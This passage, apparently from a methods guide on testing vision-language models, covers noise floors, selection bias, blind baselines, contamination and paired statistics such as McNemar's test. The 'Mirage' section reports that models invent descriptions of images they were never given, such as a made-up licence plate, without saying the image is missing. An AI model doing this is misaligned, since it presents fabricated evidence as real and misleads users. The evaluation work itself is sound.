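| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
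| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| Mean of 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

Better models flipped less often, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable, averaged 13.4%. The mixed column is less certain than the others because another AI model judged whether the free-text answers agreed. On questions with short gold answers, this method gave flip rates 5 to 11 points higher than a direct comparison with the gold answers.

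None of these figures separates the effect of order from noise. For the control, Paruchuri and colleagues submitted one ordering six times and calculated

excess flip rate = flip rate over six orderings − flip rate over six repeats of one ordering.

They ran it with two Gemini models at temperature 0. MedXpertQA, the second task below, consists of difficult medical questions with passages of evidence.

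| | Reordered (%) | Repeated (%) | Excess (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedFrameQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| MedFrameQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Reordering produced more flips than repetition in all four rows, but in three of them the noise floor is more than half of the flip rate. Without the repetition control, a tester would have attributed all of the flips to order. The differences are also small. Four points on the 195 remaining MedFrameQA questions is about eight questions, too few to take at face value without a confidence interval.

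Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control on only eight of the audit's combinations of model and task, all with these two Gemini models, and set aside two because they used Mantis-Eval. Four of the remaining six are in the table. The other two used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and the excess made up 51–75% of their flips. The 16 other models have no matching noise floor, so it is unknown how much of the 35% average is due to order.

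In a separate check of noise in the commercial models, the share of cases with any disagreement among three identical calls ranged from 6.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. When Paruchuri and colleagues took a majority vote of the three calls for each ordering, the flip rate between orderings stayed within four percentage points of its earlier value. They take this as a sign that noise does not dominate their results. Majority voting removes occasional slips, because an answer that comes up 2% of the time wins a vote of three only about 0.1% of the time. But an answer that comes up 40% of the time still wins about 35% of such votes, so the check can't rule out noise on questions where the model is nearly undecided.

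The noise floor also matters when testing remedies. Asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering cut its flip rate on a sample of MedXpertQA from 30% to 18%, but left it at 29% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images. The drop on MedXpertQA could mean the model became less sensitive to order, or only that its answers became less random. Repeating one ordering with the new prompt would distinguish the two.

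### Why the number of calls must match

More calls give a model more chances to disagree with itself. Suppose it gives its usual answer to an item with probability 1 − *p* and some other answer with probability *p*. In *K* calls, the answers all agree if every one is the usual answer or every one is the other answer. The probability of at least one flip is therefore

1 − *p*^*K* − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

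| Probability of the minority answer | 2 calls (%) | 3 calls (%) | 6 calls (%) | 10 calls (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 18.0 | 27.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 |
| 30% | 42.0 | 63.0 | 88.2 | 97.2 |

Suppose a model ignores order completely and gives a minority answer 2% of the time. A tester who tries six orderings but runs the original only twice will find a flip rate of 11.4% and a noise floor of 3.9%. The 7.5-point difference comes entirely from the unequal number of calls, yet it is about as large as the real excess for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MedFrameQA.

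A paired-input benchmark usually makes one call per image, so its noise floor should be the disagreement between two calls on the same image. If a tester has more than two calls on that image, averaging the disagreement across pairs of calls estimates the same quantity more precisely.

High noise can also hide an effect. In the last row of the table, an item that gets its minority answer 30% of the time flips in 88% of six-call repeats, so reordering can add at most 12 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's excess on reordered options fell from 5.2 to 1.7 points at temperatures of 0.7 and above. Random variation had already flipped many of the sensitive items, so this drop doesn't show that order matters less at higher temperatures.

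### Why both images need repeating

A model can be more consistent on one image than on the other, so the excess over the noise floor depends on which image is repeated to measure that floor. Suppose a model answers "yes" 98% of the time for the first image and 90% of the time for the second. One call on each image gives different answers 11.6% of the time. Two calls on the first image differ 3.9% of the time, and subtracting that floor leaves an excess of 7.7 points. Two calls on the second image differ 18% of the time, which gives an excess of −6.4 points.

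Averaging the two floors solves this. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of "yes" for the two images, then

*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) − ½[2*a*(1 − *a*) + 2*b*(1 − *b*)] = (*a* − *b*)².

Apart from sampling error, the excess is now zero when the probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. In the example, an 8-point fall in the probability of "yes" produces an excess of only 0.6 points, so a low excess flip rate doesn't mean that the change has no effect on the model.

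Facet-Probe repeated only one ordering of each item. If the models answer less consistently under other orderings, its excess includes that loss of consistency as well as changes in the answer a model prefers.

### Floors differ between tasks and services

Chen and colleagues measured much lower noise floors. They ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature 0, and each task required a model to call software functions with the right arguments. Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge from 43 home videos whether a child showed signs of autism, also at temperature 0. The table compares their results with those from Facet-Probe.

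| Task | Model | Calls per item | Items that flipped (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calls | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.7 |
| Function calls | Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 2.0 |
| Function calls | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 2.7 |
| MedFrameQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 3 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 11 |
| Home videos | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 16.3 |

The home videos have the highest noise floor despite having the fewest calls, so the number of calls can't explain the difference. Part of it comes from what counts as a flip. Chen and colleagues recorded only whether a task passed or failed, so two different wrong calls count as the same result. Li and colleagues used three different seeds, so their requests were not strictly identical. The tasks are also very different. A function call is short and usually has a clear solution, whereas a judgement about a child's behaviour can be so close that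 a tiny disturbance reverses it.

Even for one model and one set of videos, the noise floor depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues tried eight configurations of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the share of videos whose label changed when the same input was repeated ranged from 16.3% to 37.2%. In one configuration, Gemini listed the behaviours it saw and a fixed formula turned the list into a label. The formula always gives the same label for the same list, but the lists varied between runs, so 18.6% of the labels still changed.

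A tester who used the 2.7% from function calls for a test on home videos would therefore mistake most of the noise for an effect. The noise floor has to come from the same items, prompt and service as the test. It also has to come from the same period, because Chen and colleagues warn that later versions of a service may behave differently.

They also reworded each request in four ways that kept its meaning, and report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repetition. The ratio is misleading. It divides the variation in results on single tasks by the variation in average scores over all 150 tasks, and averages vary much less. The paper's tables make it possible to compare like with like, because squaring the standard deviations for single tasks gives roughly the share of tasks on which two runs disagree:

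| | Two identical runs (%) | Two typical wordings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2 | 3.4 |

On this scale, rewording clearly affected two of the models. For Llama 3.3 70B, it caused no more disagreement than repetition did.

### Keeping only the items a model got right

If a model is noisy, discarding the items it gets wrong at the start produces apparent failures even when changing the input has no effect. Testers often discard these items because it seems pointless to test whether a change will break an answer that was already wrong.

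Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 1,000 items. On the first run it gets 800 right, and the tester keeps only those. The tester then makes a change that has no effect and reruns the 800 items. The model still has an 80% chance on each, so it gets about 640 right, and the change appears to have made 20% of the answers wrong. The model would also have got about 160 of the 200 discarded items right, bringing the total back to about 800.

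The size of the error depends on how the uncertainty is spread across items. If the model always gets 600 items right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 400, its accuracy is still 80%. The tester keeps the 600 and about 200 of the uncertain items, and the model then misses about 100 of these 800, or 12.5%. In general, the apparent failure rate is the average of *r*(1 − *r*) divided by the average of *r*, where *r* is the probability of a right answer on an item. It is zero only if the model always gives the same result on each item.

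In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) look for small changes to an image or prompt that make a model misplace the box it draws around an object. The model's score is the area its box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. An image stays in the test only if the model scores at least 0.5 before any change, and a score below 0.25 afterwards counts as a failure. Because of the gap between these thresholds, a small random shift in the score won't turn a success into a failure.

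But the method can try up to 5,050 altered versions of each input. If a model failed at random once in 10,000 calls, there would be a 40% chance of at least one failure in that many attempts. The noise may be close to zero, because Weissl and colleagues switched sampling off and ran open-weight models on their own hardware, where other users' requests couldn't affect the arithmetic. Making the same number of calls with the image and prompt unchanged would test this.

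Selection also leaves each model with a different set of items. Of 100 photographs that each showed several objects of one kind, selection kept 94 for Qwen3-VL and 13 for Kimi-VL. A difference between their failure rates could come from the photographs as well as from the models.

To select items without creating a false effect, the tester runs the unchanged input twice, using the first run only to choose the items and the second as the baseline. In the example with 1,000 items, the model then gets about 640 of the 800 selected items right in both the baseline run and the run with the ineffective change. A stricter filter, such as requiring five right answers in a row, removes many uncertain items but still needs a separate baseline, because an item the model has an 80% chance of getting right passes that filter about a third of the time, and its chance on the next run is still 80%.

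Comparing accuracy on all 1,000 items with and without the change is simpler than selecting items. It also avoids the opposite error, which arises when someone tests a remedy only on items the model got wrong. In the first example, a remedy that does nothing would appear to correct 80% of those items.

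## Testing without the image

Testers remove the image to find out how many questions a model can answer from the wording and general knowledge alone. The model's score without the images is called the *blind baseline*. If a model answers "2" to "How many legs does this chicken have?" with no picture attached, the same answer for a picture of an ordinary chicken is weak evidence that it counted the legs.

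There are several ways to take the evidence away, and they measure different things:

| Control | What the model gets | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No image | The question alone | How far wording and general knowledge suffice |
| Blank image | The question and a plain black picture | What the model does with a picture that contains no evidence |
| Noise image | The question and random pixels | The same, with a picture that doesn't look empty |
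| Mismatched image | The question and another item's picture | Whether the model needs the right picture |
| Trained blind model | The question alone, after training on the benchmark's other questions | Which patterns in the questions a model could learn |

Except when using the trained blind model, auditors should test the same model with and without the image. In their survey *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn against comparing a text-only model with a different model that accepts images. The second model may score higher because it has more trainable parameters, even if the images contribute nothing.

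### A blank image is still an image

The correct answer to "Is there a dog in this picture?" is "no" if the picture is black. If no picture is attached, the question has no correct answer, and the model should point that out. When black pictures replace the originals on a benchmark where half of the gold answers are "no", a model that correctly answers "no" every time scores 50%, the same as guessing.

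Lan and colleagues gave models a third option, "unknown", on yes/no questions. When they mixed each photograph with 75% random noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. With no image, both chose it 0% of the time. InternVL3-8B chose it more often without an image (11%) than with noise (1%). A tester could therefore conclude that Qwen3-VL-32B can or can't tell when it lacks evidence, depending on whether they used only noisy images or only missing ones.

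A mismatched image is closer to normal use, because the model receives a real picture. Sim and colleagues describe the Perceptual Score, a 2021 measure that shuffles the images among the test items and records how far accuracy falls. But the new image can support the original answer by chance. If the question is whether a photograph contains a dog, and half of the photographs do, a model that reads every picture perfectly will match the original gold answer about half the time after shuffling.

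*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on 19,004 combinations of question and image. These were split equally between the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field and a black image. The models answered without the right image in 57.3% to 75.0% of all combinations. Since only three quarters of the combinations lacked the right image, the models answered 76–100% of the questions they should have declined. When the prompt also asked them to classify the image, the more capable models rejected many of the unsuitable images.

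Some of those answers may have been reasonable. If the question is "Is the heart enlarged?" and the image is another patient's chest X-ray, nothing in the input shows that the X-ray is the wrong one, and the model can answer correctly for the patient shown. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which trains models to refuse unsuitable images, reports that the remaining errors are concentrated where right and wrong images are hard to tell apart. Wrong images from the same field are therefore a good way to test whether an answer depends on the particular image, but they don't reliably show whether a model refuses when it should.

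### What models do when the image is missing

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how leading models of late 2025 respond to questions about images that don't exist. They wrote Phantom-0, 200 questions in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and submitted them with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a *mirage*.

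Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages (descriptions of images it had not been given) for more than 60% of the questions on average. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342". For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

The judge checked whether a reply admitted that the image was missing, not whether it described an invented one, so a bare answer based on general knowledge would also count as a mirage. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that answering from the text alone and forming an internal representation of absent visual content are separate faults. The paper reports activation patterns in two open-weight models that fit this distinction, but leaves a causal test to future work. If the distinction is right, rewriting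 the questions would help with the first fault but not the second.

Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, three general and three medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, and the medical ones were near the top of that range.

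GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told that the image had been removed and that it should guess than when the image was removed without notice. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in this comparison. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions from 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. The model had the same questions and options either way, so a difference in available evidence can't explain the drop. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it could see an image uses patterns in the question that it doesn't use when told to guess.

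A test of one model with one added instruction can't establish that explanation, especially since the instruction also asked for a written reason. But the result does show that screening questions by asking a model to guess can miss some that the model would answer correctly if it weren't told the image was missing. Testers should use the normal prompt for the blind baseline and report any run with a guessing instruction separately.

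ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions and answers, without the images. On the held-out test, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

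The result shows that the questions and options in ReXVQA contain enough patterns for a model to reach a very high score without the images, so a high score is not evidence that a model can read X-rays. This model can't read them at all, and it was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, so its score doesn't mean that it is better than radiologists at reading X-rays.

Blind scores aren't always high. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks. On the original questions, six open-weight models scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it. These models were smaller than the ones in *Mirage*, and another AI model graded their answers. A reply that no image was attached would count as wrong, so a low blind score can mean either that the model declined to answer or that the question's wording didn't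 reveal the answer. Auditors should report the number of such replies alongside the score.

### The ratio of blind to full accuracy

The 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues report is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. This ratio includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on yes/no questions with images and 50% without them has a ratio of 63%, even though it is only guessing when it has no image.

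Subtracting the chance level *c* from both accuracies solves this problem. If *B* is the blind accuracy and *F* the full accuracy, the corrected ratio is

(*B* − *c*) / (*F* − *c*).

In the example, this is (50 − 50) / (80 − 50), or zero. Two models on MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, show how much the correction can matter:

| | Blind accuracy (%) | Full accuracy (%) | Ratio (%) | Corrected ratio (%) |
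| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

GPT-5.1 achieves more than half of its above-chance accuracy without the images, while Gemini-3-Pro achieves a quarter. Asadi and colleagues published counts for three models on three of the six benchmarks. In these results, the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them, uncorrected for chance, ranges from 47% to 75% and averages 63%. An overall average of 70–80% therefore requires much higher ratios in the remaining results. One of the other benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions, so guessing alone makes the ratio at least 50%.

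Asadi and colleagues also stress that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. This is almost guaranteed on yes/no questions, since guessing gets 50% and images can add at most 50 points.

Even the corrected ratio is a better measure of the questions than of how a model uses images. A model that knows a lot about medicine may answer correctly without an X-ray and still use one when it's provided. Asadi and colleagues accept that their results don't show that models never use images. To find out whether a model uses the image, the tester has to change it so that the expected answer is wrong.

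### What the B-Clean filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a filter that removes questions models can answer without the image. Each model being compared first answers the benchmark questions without images. B-Clean removes every question that at least one model gets right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images.

A filter that uses three models removes many questions by chance alone. A model guessing among four options is wrong with probability 3/4, so three independent guessers are all wrong with probability (3/4)³, or 42%. The filter would remove the other 58% of questions. With five options, it would remove 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%.

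| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer options | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Questions before filtering | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
| Removed if all three models guessed (%) | 58 | 49 | 49 |
| Actually removed (%) | 75 | 74 | 77 |
| Questions kept | 428 | 514 | 240 |

So although the filter removed three quarters of the questions, that doesn't mean three quarters can be answered from the text. The models scored well above chance, so the wording clearly helped them, but on MicroVQA they were mostly right about different questions. The filter kept 23% of the questions, close to the 21% it would have kept if the models' correct answers without the image had been independent. If the wording had given away the answers to one group of questions, the models would have tended to succeed on the same ones. It seems more likely that they could rule out some options on many questions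 and guessed among the rest. On the other two benchmarks, their successes overlapped more.

The questions that survive are also an unusual sample. Suppose a model ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question. It scores zero on the filtered benchmark, because the filter has removed every question it would get right. The same selection lowers the score of a model that only sometimes falls back on its blind answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 ended up below the 20% chance level on MicroVQA:

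| Accuracy with images (%) | MMMU-Pro, all | MMMU-Pro, kept | MedXpertQA-MM, all | MedXpertQA-MM, kept | MicroVQA, all | MicroVQA, kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 72.8 | 77.8 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 68.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 41.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

The filter reversed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro on two benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues see as a sign that non-visual answers had distorted the original rankings. The new order depends on very few answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro now leads on MMMU-Pro by 1.1 points, or about five questions, and GPT-5.1 leads on MedXpertQA-MM by 2 points, or about ten questions, after trailing by only 0.4. GPT-5.1's loss of its 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance. But Gemini-2.5-Pro did no better on the removed questions than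 on the kept ones, which is odd if the removed questions were easier. Its two scores may come from different set-ups, which is worth checking.

Asadi and colleagues say that filtered scores should be used only to compare the models that took part in the filtering. A fairer filter would run each model several times without the image, shuffling the options each time. A model guessing at random among four options would be right in at least four of five runs only 1.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a single run. This would not rule out luck when a model consistently prefers one answer for no good reason and that answer happens to be right.

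### What pairing solves

An answer-changing pair guards against lucky correct answers without removing anything, because a model that gives the same answer to both inputs fails the pair. This holds whether the answer came from general knowledge, a pattern in the wording or a memorised test item.

A blind run is still useful on such pairs. A model that gets identical text for both variants can't tell them apart, so its pair accuracy should not exceed the level that random variation produces. If it does, something in the text differs between the variants, such as a file name that includes the word "edited". The blind answer also helps explain failures. A model that answers "2" for the three-legged chicken both with and without the image is probably relying on its prior about chickens.

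Patterns in the options can still help a model that makes little use of the image. Suppose each question has four numbers as options, and the two gold answers in a pair are always consecutive while the other two options are far from them. A model that learns this pattern can guess between the two consecutive numbers, which raises its expected pair accuracy from 6.25% to 25%. Pairing also doesn't help when the difference between the images reveals which one was edited.

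A text-only model fails only because both items in a pair have the same text. When the image is fixed and the text varies, the model may be able to answer from the text alone.

### How SugarCrepe repaired fixed-image tests

Several benchmarks show a model one photograph with two captions, only one of which is right. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that programs had made many of the wrong captions by replacing or rearranging words. This produced captions like "The grass is eating the horse," which anyone can reject without seeing the photograph.

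One study tested two text-only models, the first rating how plausible a sentence is and the second rating its grammar. Each model chose the caption it rated higher. On nine of the ten benchmark tasks, these blind models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, which was given the photograph.

To repair the problem, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and made sense. People then discarded captions that were still true of the photograph, such as one that replaced "child" with "girl" when the child was a girl. The last step balanced what differences remained. For each item they calculated two gaps,

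*g₁* = plausibility of the right caption − plausibility of the wrong caption,

*g₂* = grammar rating of the right caption − grammar rating of the wrong caption.

They divided the possible values of *g₁* and *g₂* into a grid and paired each cell with the one at (−*g₁*, −*g₂*). They then randomly discarded items from the fuller cell in each pair until both held the same number, so the right caption had the higher rating about half the time. On the remaining 7,512 items, both blind models scored between 49% and 50%, where chance is 50%.

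Results on SugarCrepe showed that most of the apparent improvement from one method of training CLIP had come from learning to recognise badly made captions. The method trained CLIP to reject wrong captions made by replacing words. On a test with the old kind of caption, it raised accuracy from 77.1% with ordinary training to 94.5%, close to the human score of 95.3%. On SugarCrepe's replaced-word captions, it raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%.

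The 50% scores come from the balancing, so they don't rule out other cues. According to *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025), blind rules based on caption length or likelihood under a language model still match CLIP on several benchmarks of this type. Filtering against known blind models therefore isn't enough, and the paper recommends matching the images as well as the texts. *BiVLC* (2024) does this for SugarCrepe by adding an image that fits each wrong caption, which turns each item into a crossed set.

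### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind baseline measures what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn to answer. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend that designers train a blind model on their benchmark before releasing the benchmark. They split the questions into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four parts with the gold answers, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, so every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.

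| | Blind score before training (%) | Blind score after training (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The largest gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions were generated from templates. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

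On MMMU, the blind model learned almost nothing from the other questions, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably from general knowledge. Rebalancing the answers would help with VSI-Bench but not with MMMU.

Patterns like these can make training look more successful than it is. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions about other videos, written with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement didn't require the video.

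Removing 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with hand-written rules aimed at predictable answers lowered the trained model's score without video from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with video from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. On MMMU, removing the 100 most learnable questions had no more effect than random removal.

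For a paired-input benchmark, both members of a pair have to be in the same part of the split. If the blind model trains on the chicken question with the answer "2" and is then tested on the same question with the gold answer "3", memorising the first answer makes it fail. Its score can fall below chance and hide patterns it did learn. In answer-preserving pairs, memorising the first answer would raise the score. Brown and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with questions about the same room. Keeping each room's questions together reduced the gain on VSI-Bench from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

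A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger model might find shortcuts that the tested model missed. Testing without the image also can't detect shortcuts in the image itself.

### When published pairs enter training data

Asadi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks end up in the next generation of models' training data. In one experiment, adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The model may have learned the patterns of these datasets or seen some of the test questions, but a benchmark's name also indicates its subject and difficulty. The prompts for all six benchmarks in their main experiment included the name, so this effect may account for part of the blind accuracies they report.

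Filtering doesn't give lasting protection. MMMU-Pro excludes MMMU questions that text-only models could answer, but the three models in the B-Clean experiment still got 45–50% of its four-option questions right without images.

Memorising one answer per question doesn't help with pairs, but a model trained on both images with their answers only has to recognise which image it was given. It could pass the chicken pair by recalling which picture goes with "3". Even a leaked list of answers without the images helps, because it narrows the choice to the two gold answers.

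The tester can check for this by making a new variant, such as a chicken with four legs, that has a third gold answer. A model that relies on the published pair will tend to answer "2" or "3". When a program draws the images, it can also generate new pairs for every test. For photographs, Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks. A builder can randomly split the pairs before publication and keep one half private. The two halves should be about equally hard, so a model that does clearly better on the published half has probably benefited from seeing it.

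## Statistics for paired results

A model may score a few points lower on edited images than on the originals because it is sensitive to the edit, or because the test happens to contain some items on which the edit did unusual harm. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) addresses this problem for language models in general by treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that the builder could have used. The benchmark score then estimates the score on the larger set, and its *standard error* measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value.

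Suppose a tester has 500 answer-preserving pairs. Variant A is the original image and variant B has an irrelevant change, such as a repainted fence. The model's answers fall into four groups:

| | Right on B | Wrong on B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on A | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| Wrong on A | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

Accuracy is 70% on A and 66% on B, so the edit appears to cost 4 points.

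### The paired standard error

To find the standard error of the 4 points, give each pair a difference *d*. It is 1 if the model is right only on A, −1 if it is right only on B, and 0 otherwise. The mean of *d* is (40 − 20)/500 = 0.04. Its variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

60/500 − 0.04² = 0.1184.

The standard error is √(0.1184/500) = 0.0154, or about 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed drop, from 1.0 to 7.0 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

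Someone who has only the two accuracies might treat them as scores on unrelated sets of questions. The standard error would then be

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) = 0.0295,

or about 2.9 points. The interval now runs from −1.8 to 9.8 points, and the same 1,000 answers no longer provide good evidence of a drop.

The paired calculation is appropriate here because the two scores rise and fall together. A question that is hard with the original fence is usually hard with the repainted one, so a sample with many hard questions lowers both scores and leaves the difference almost unchanged. In the example, the correlation between being right on A and being right on B is 0.73, so an unpaired test would need about 1,830 images of each kind to match the precision of the 500 pairs. Miller recommends the paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and the formula is the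 same for one model on two variants.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 60 *discordant pairs*, in which the model is right on exactly one variant. If the edit has no effect on accuracy, each of these is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. With *b* pairs right only on A and *c* right only on B, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 20²/60 = 6.67.

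Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time when the edit has no effect. A value of 6.67 or more occurs about 1% of the time, so the test agrees with the paired confidence interval.

The formula approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth curve. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it. Here, that correction would lower the statistic to 6.02. A computer can also calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, which is 1.3%.

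The exact version matters most when there are few discordant pairs. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 test items, in which the first method alone is right on eight items and the second alone is right on one. The uncorrected formula gives a probability of 2.0%, while the exact calculation gives 3.9%.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided exact test for checking whether a modified model has become less accurate than the original. The test checks whether the share of discordant pairs that favour the original is above one half. In the example, this share is 40/60 and the one-sided probability is 0.7%. The one-sided test is appropriate only if the tester decided before seeing the results to look only for a drop.

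McNemar's test detects a net change in accuracy, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the model had been right only on A in 100 pairs and only on B in another 100, the statistic would be zero, even though an irrelevant edit had changed whether the answer was right in 40% of pairs. The test also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. In the example, the flip rate is exactly 12% if the questions are yes/no. With more answer options, it could be as high as 38% if the answer also changed in all 130 pairs where the model was wrong on both inputs.

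For answer-changing pairs, the test compares accuracy on the two variants, which helps check whether altered images are harder. This comparison doesn't show whether one model has higher pair accuracy than another. When the test is used to compare two models' pair accuracy, *b* is the number of pairs that only the first model gets fully right, and *c* is the number that only the second does.

### Testing the excess flip rate

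McNemar's test can miss an unstable model, so a tester who wants to know whether the edit caused flips should test the excess flip rate. This requires repeated calls to measure the noise floor. Suppose the 500 questions are all yes/no, and the model answers each twice for A and twice for B.

Each item has four possible comparisons between an answer for A and an answer for B. The share of these that differ is the item's changed-input flip rate. The same-input flip rate is the average of two comparisons, one between the two answers for A and one between the two for B. Subtracting it from the changed-input flip rate gives the item's excess:

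| Pattern of answers | Items | Changed-input flips | Same-input flips | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same answer all four times | 410 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One answer twice for A, the other twice for B | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistent on one image, inconsistent on the other | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inconsistent on both images | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The changed-input flip rate averages 12% and the noise floor 7%, so the excess is 5 points. The tester can estimate the precision of this figure with a *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing new samples of items. A program draws 500 items at random from the 500 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The program keeps all four answers for each drawn item. It computes the excess for this set and repeats the procedure, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results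 form the confidence interval, which here runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points.

Some questions are close calls, and their answers flip under both the changed-input and same-input conditions. Subtracting the flips in one condition from those in the other removes this shared variation only if each item's answers are drawn together.

Shuffling the answers between the two images also directly tests whether the edit had any effect. If it had none, the four answers to an item are interchangeable. Only the 40 items with two "yes" and two "no" answers matter, because the excess of every other item is zero under any shuffle. Chance alone would put both "yes" answers on the same image in one third of the 40 items, or about 13. The observed number is 30, and chance would produce 30 or more less than once in ten million tests. The test assumes that the tester alternated the calls on A and B.

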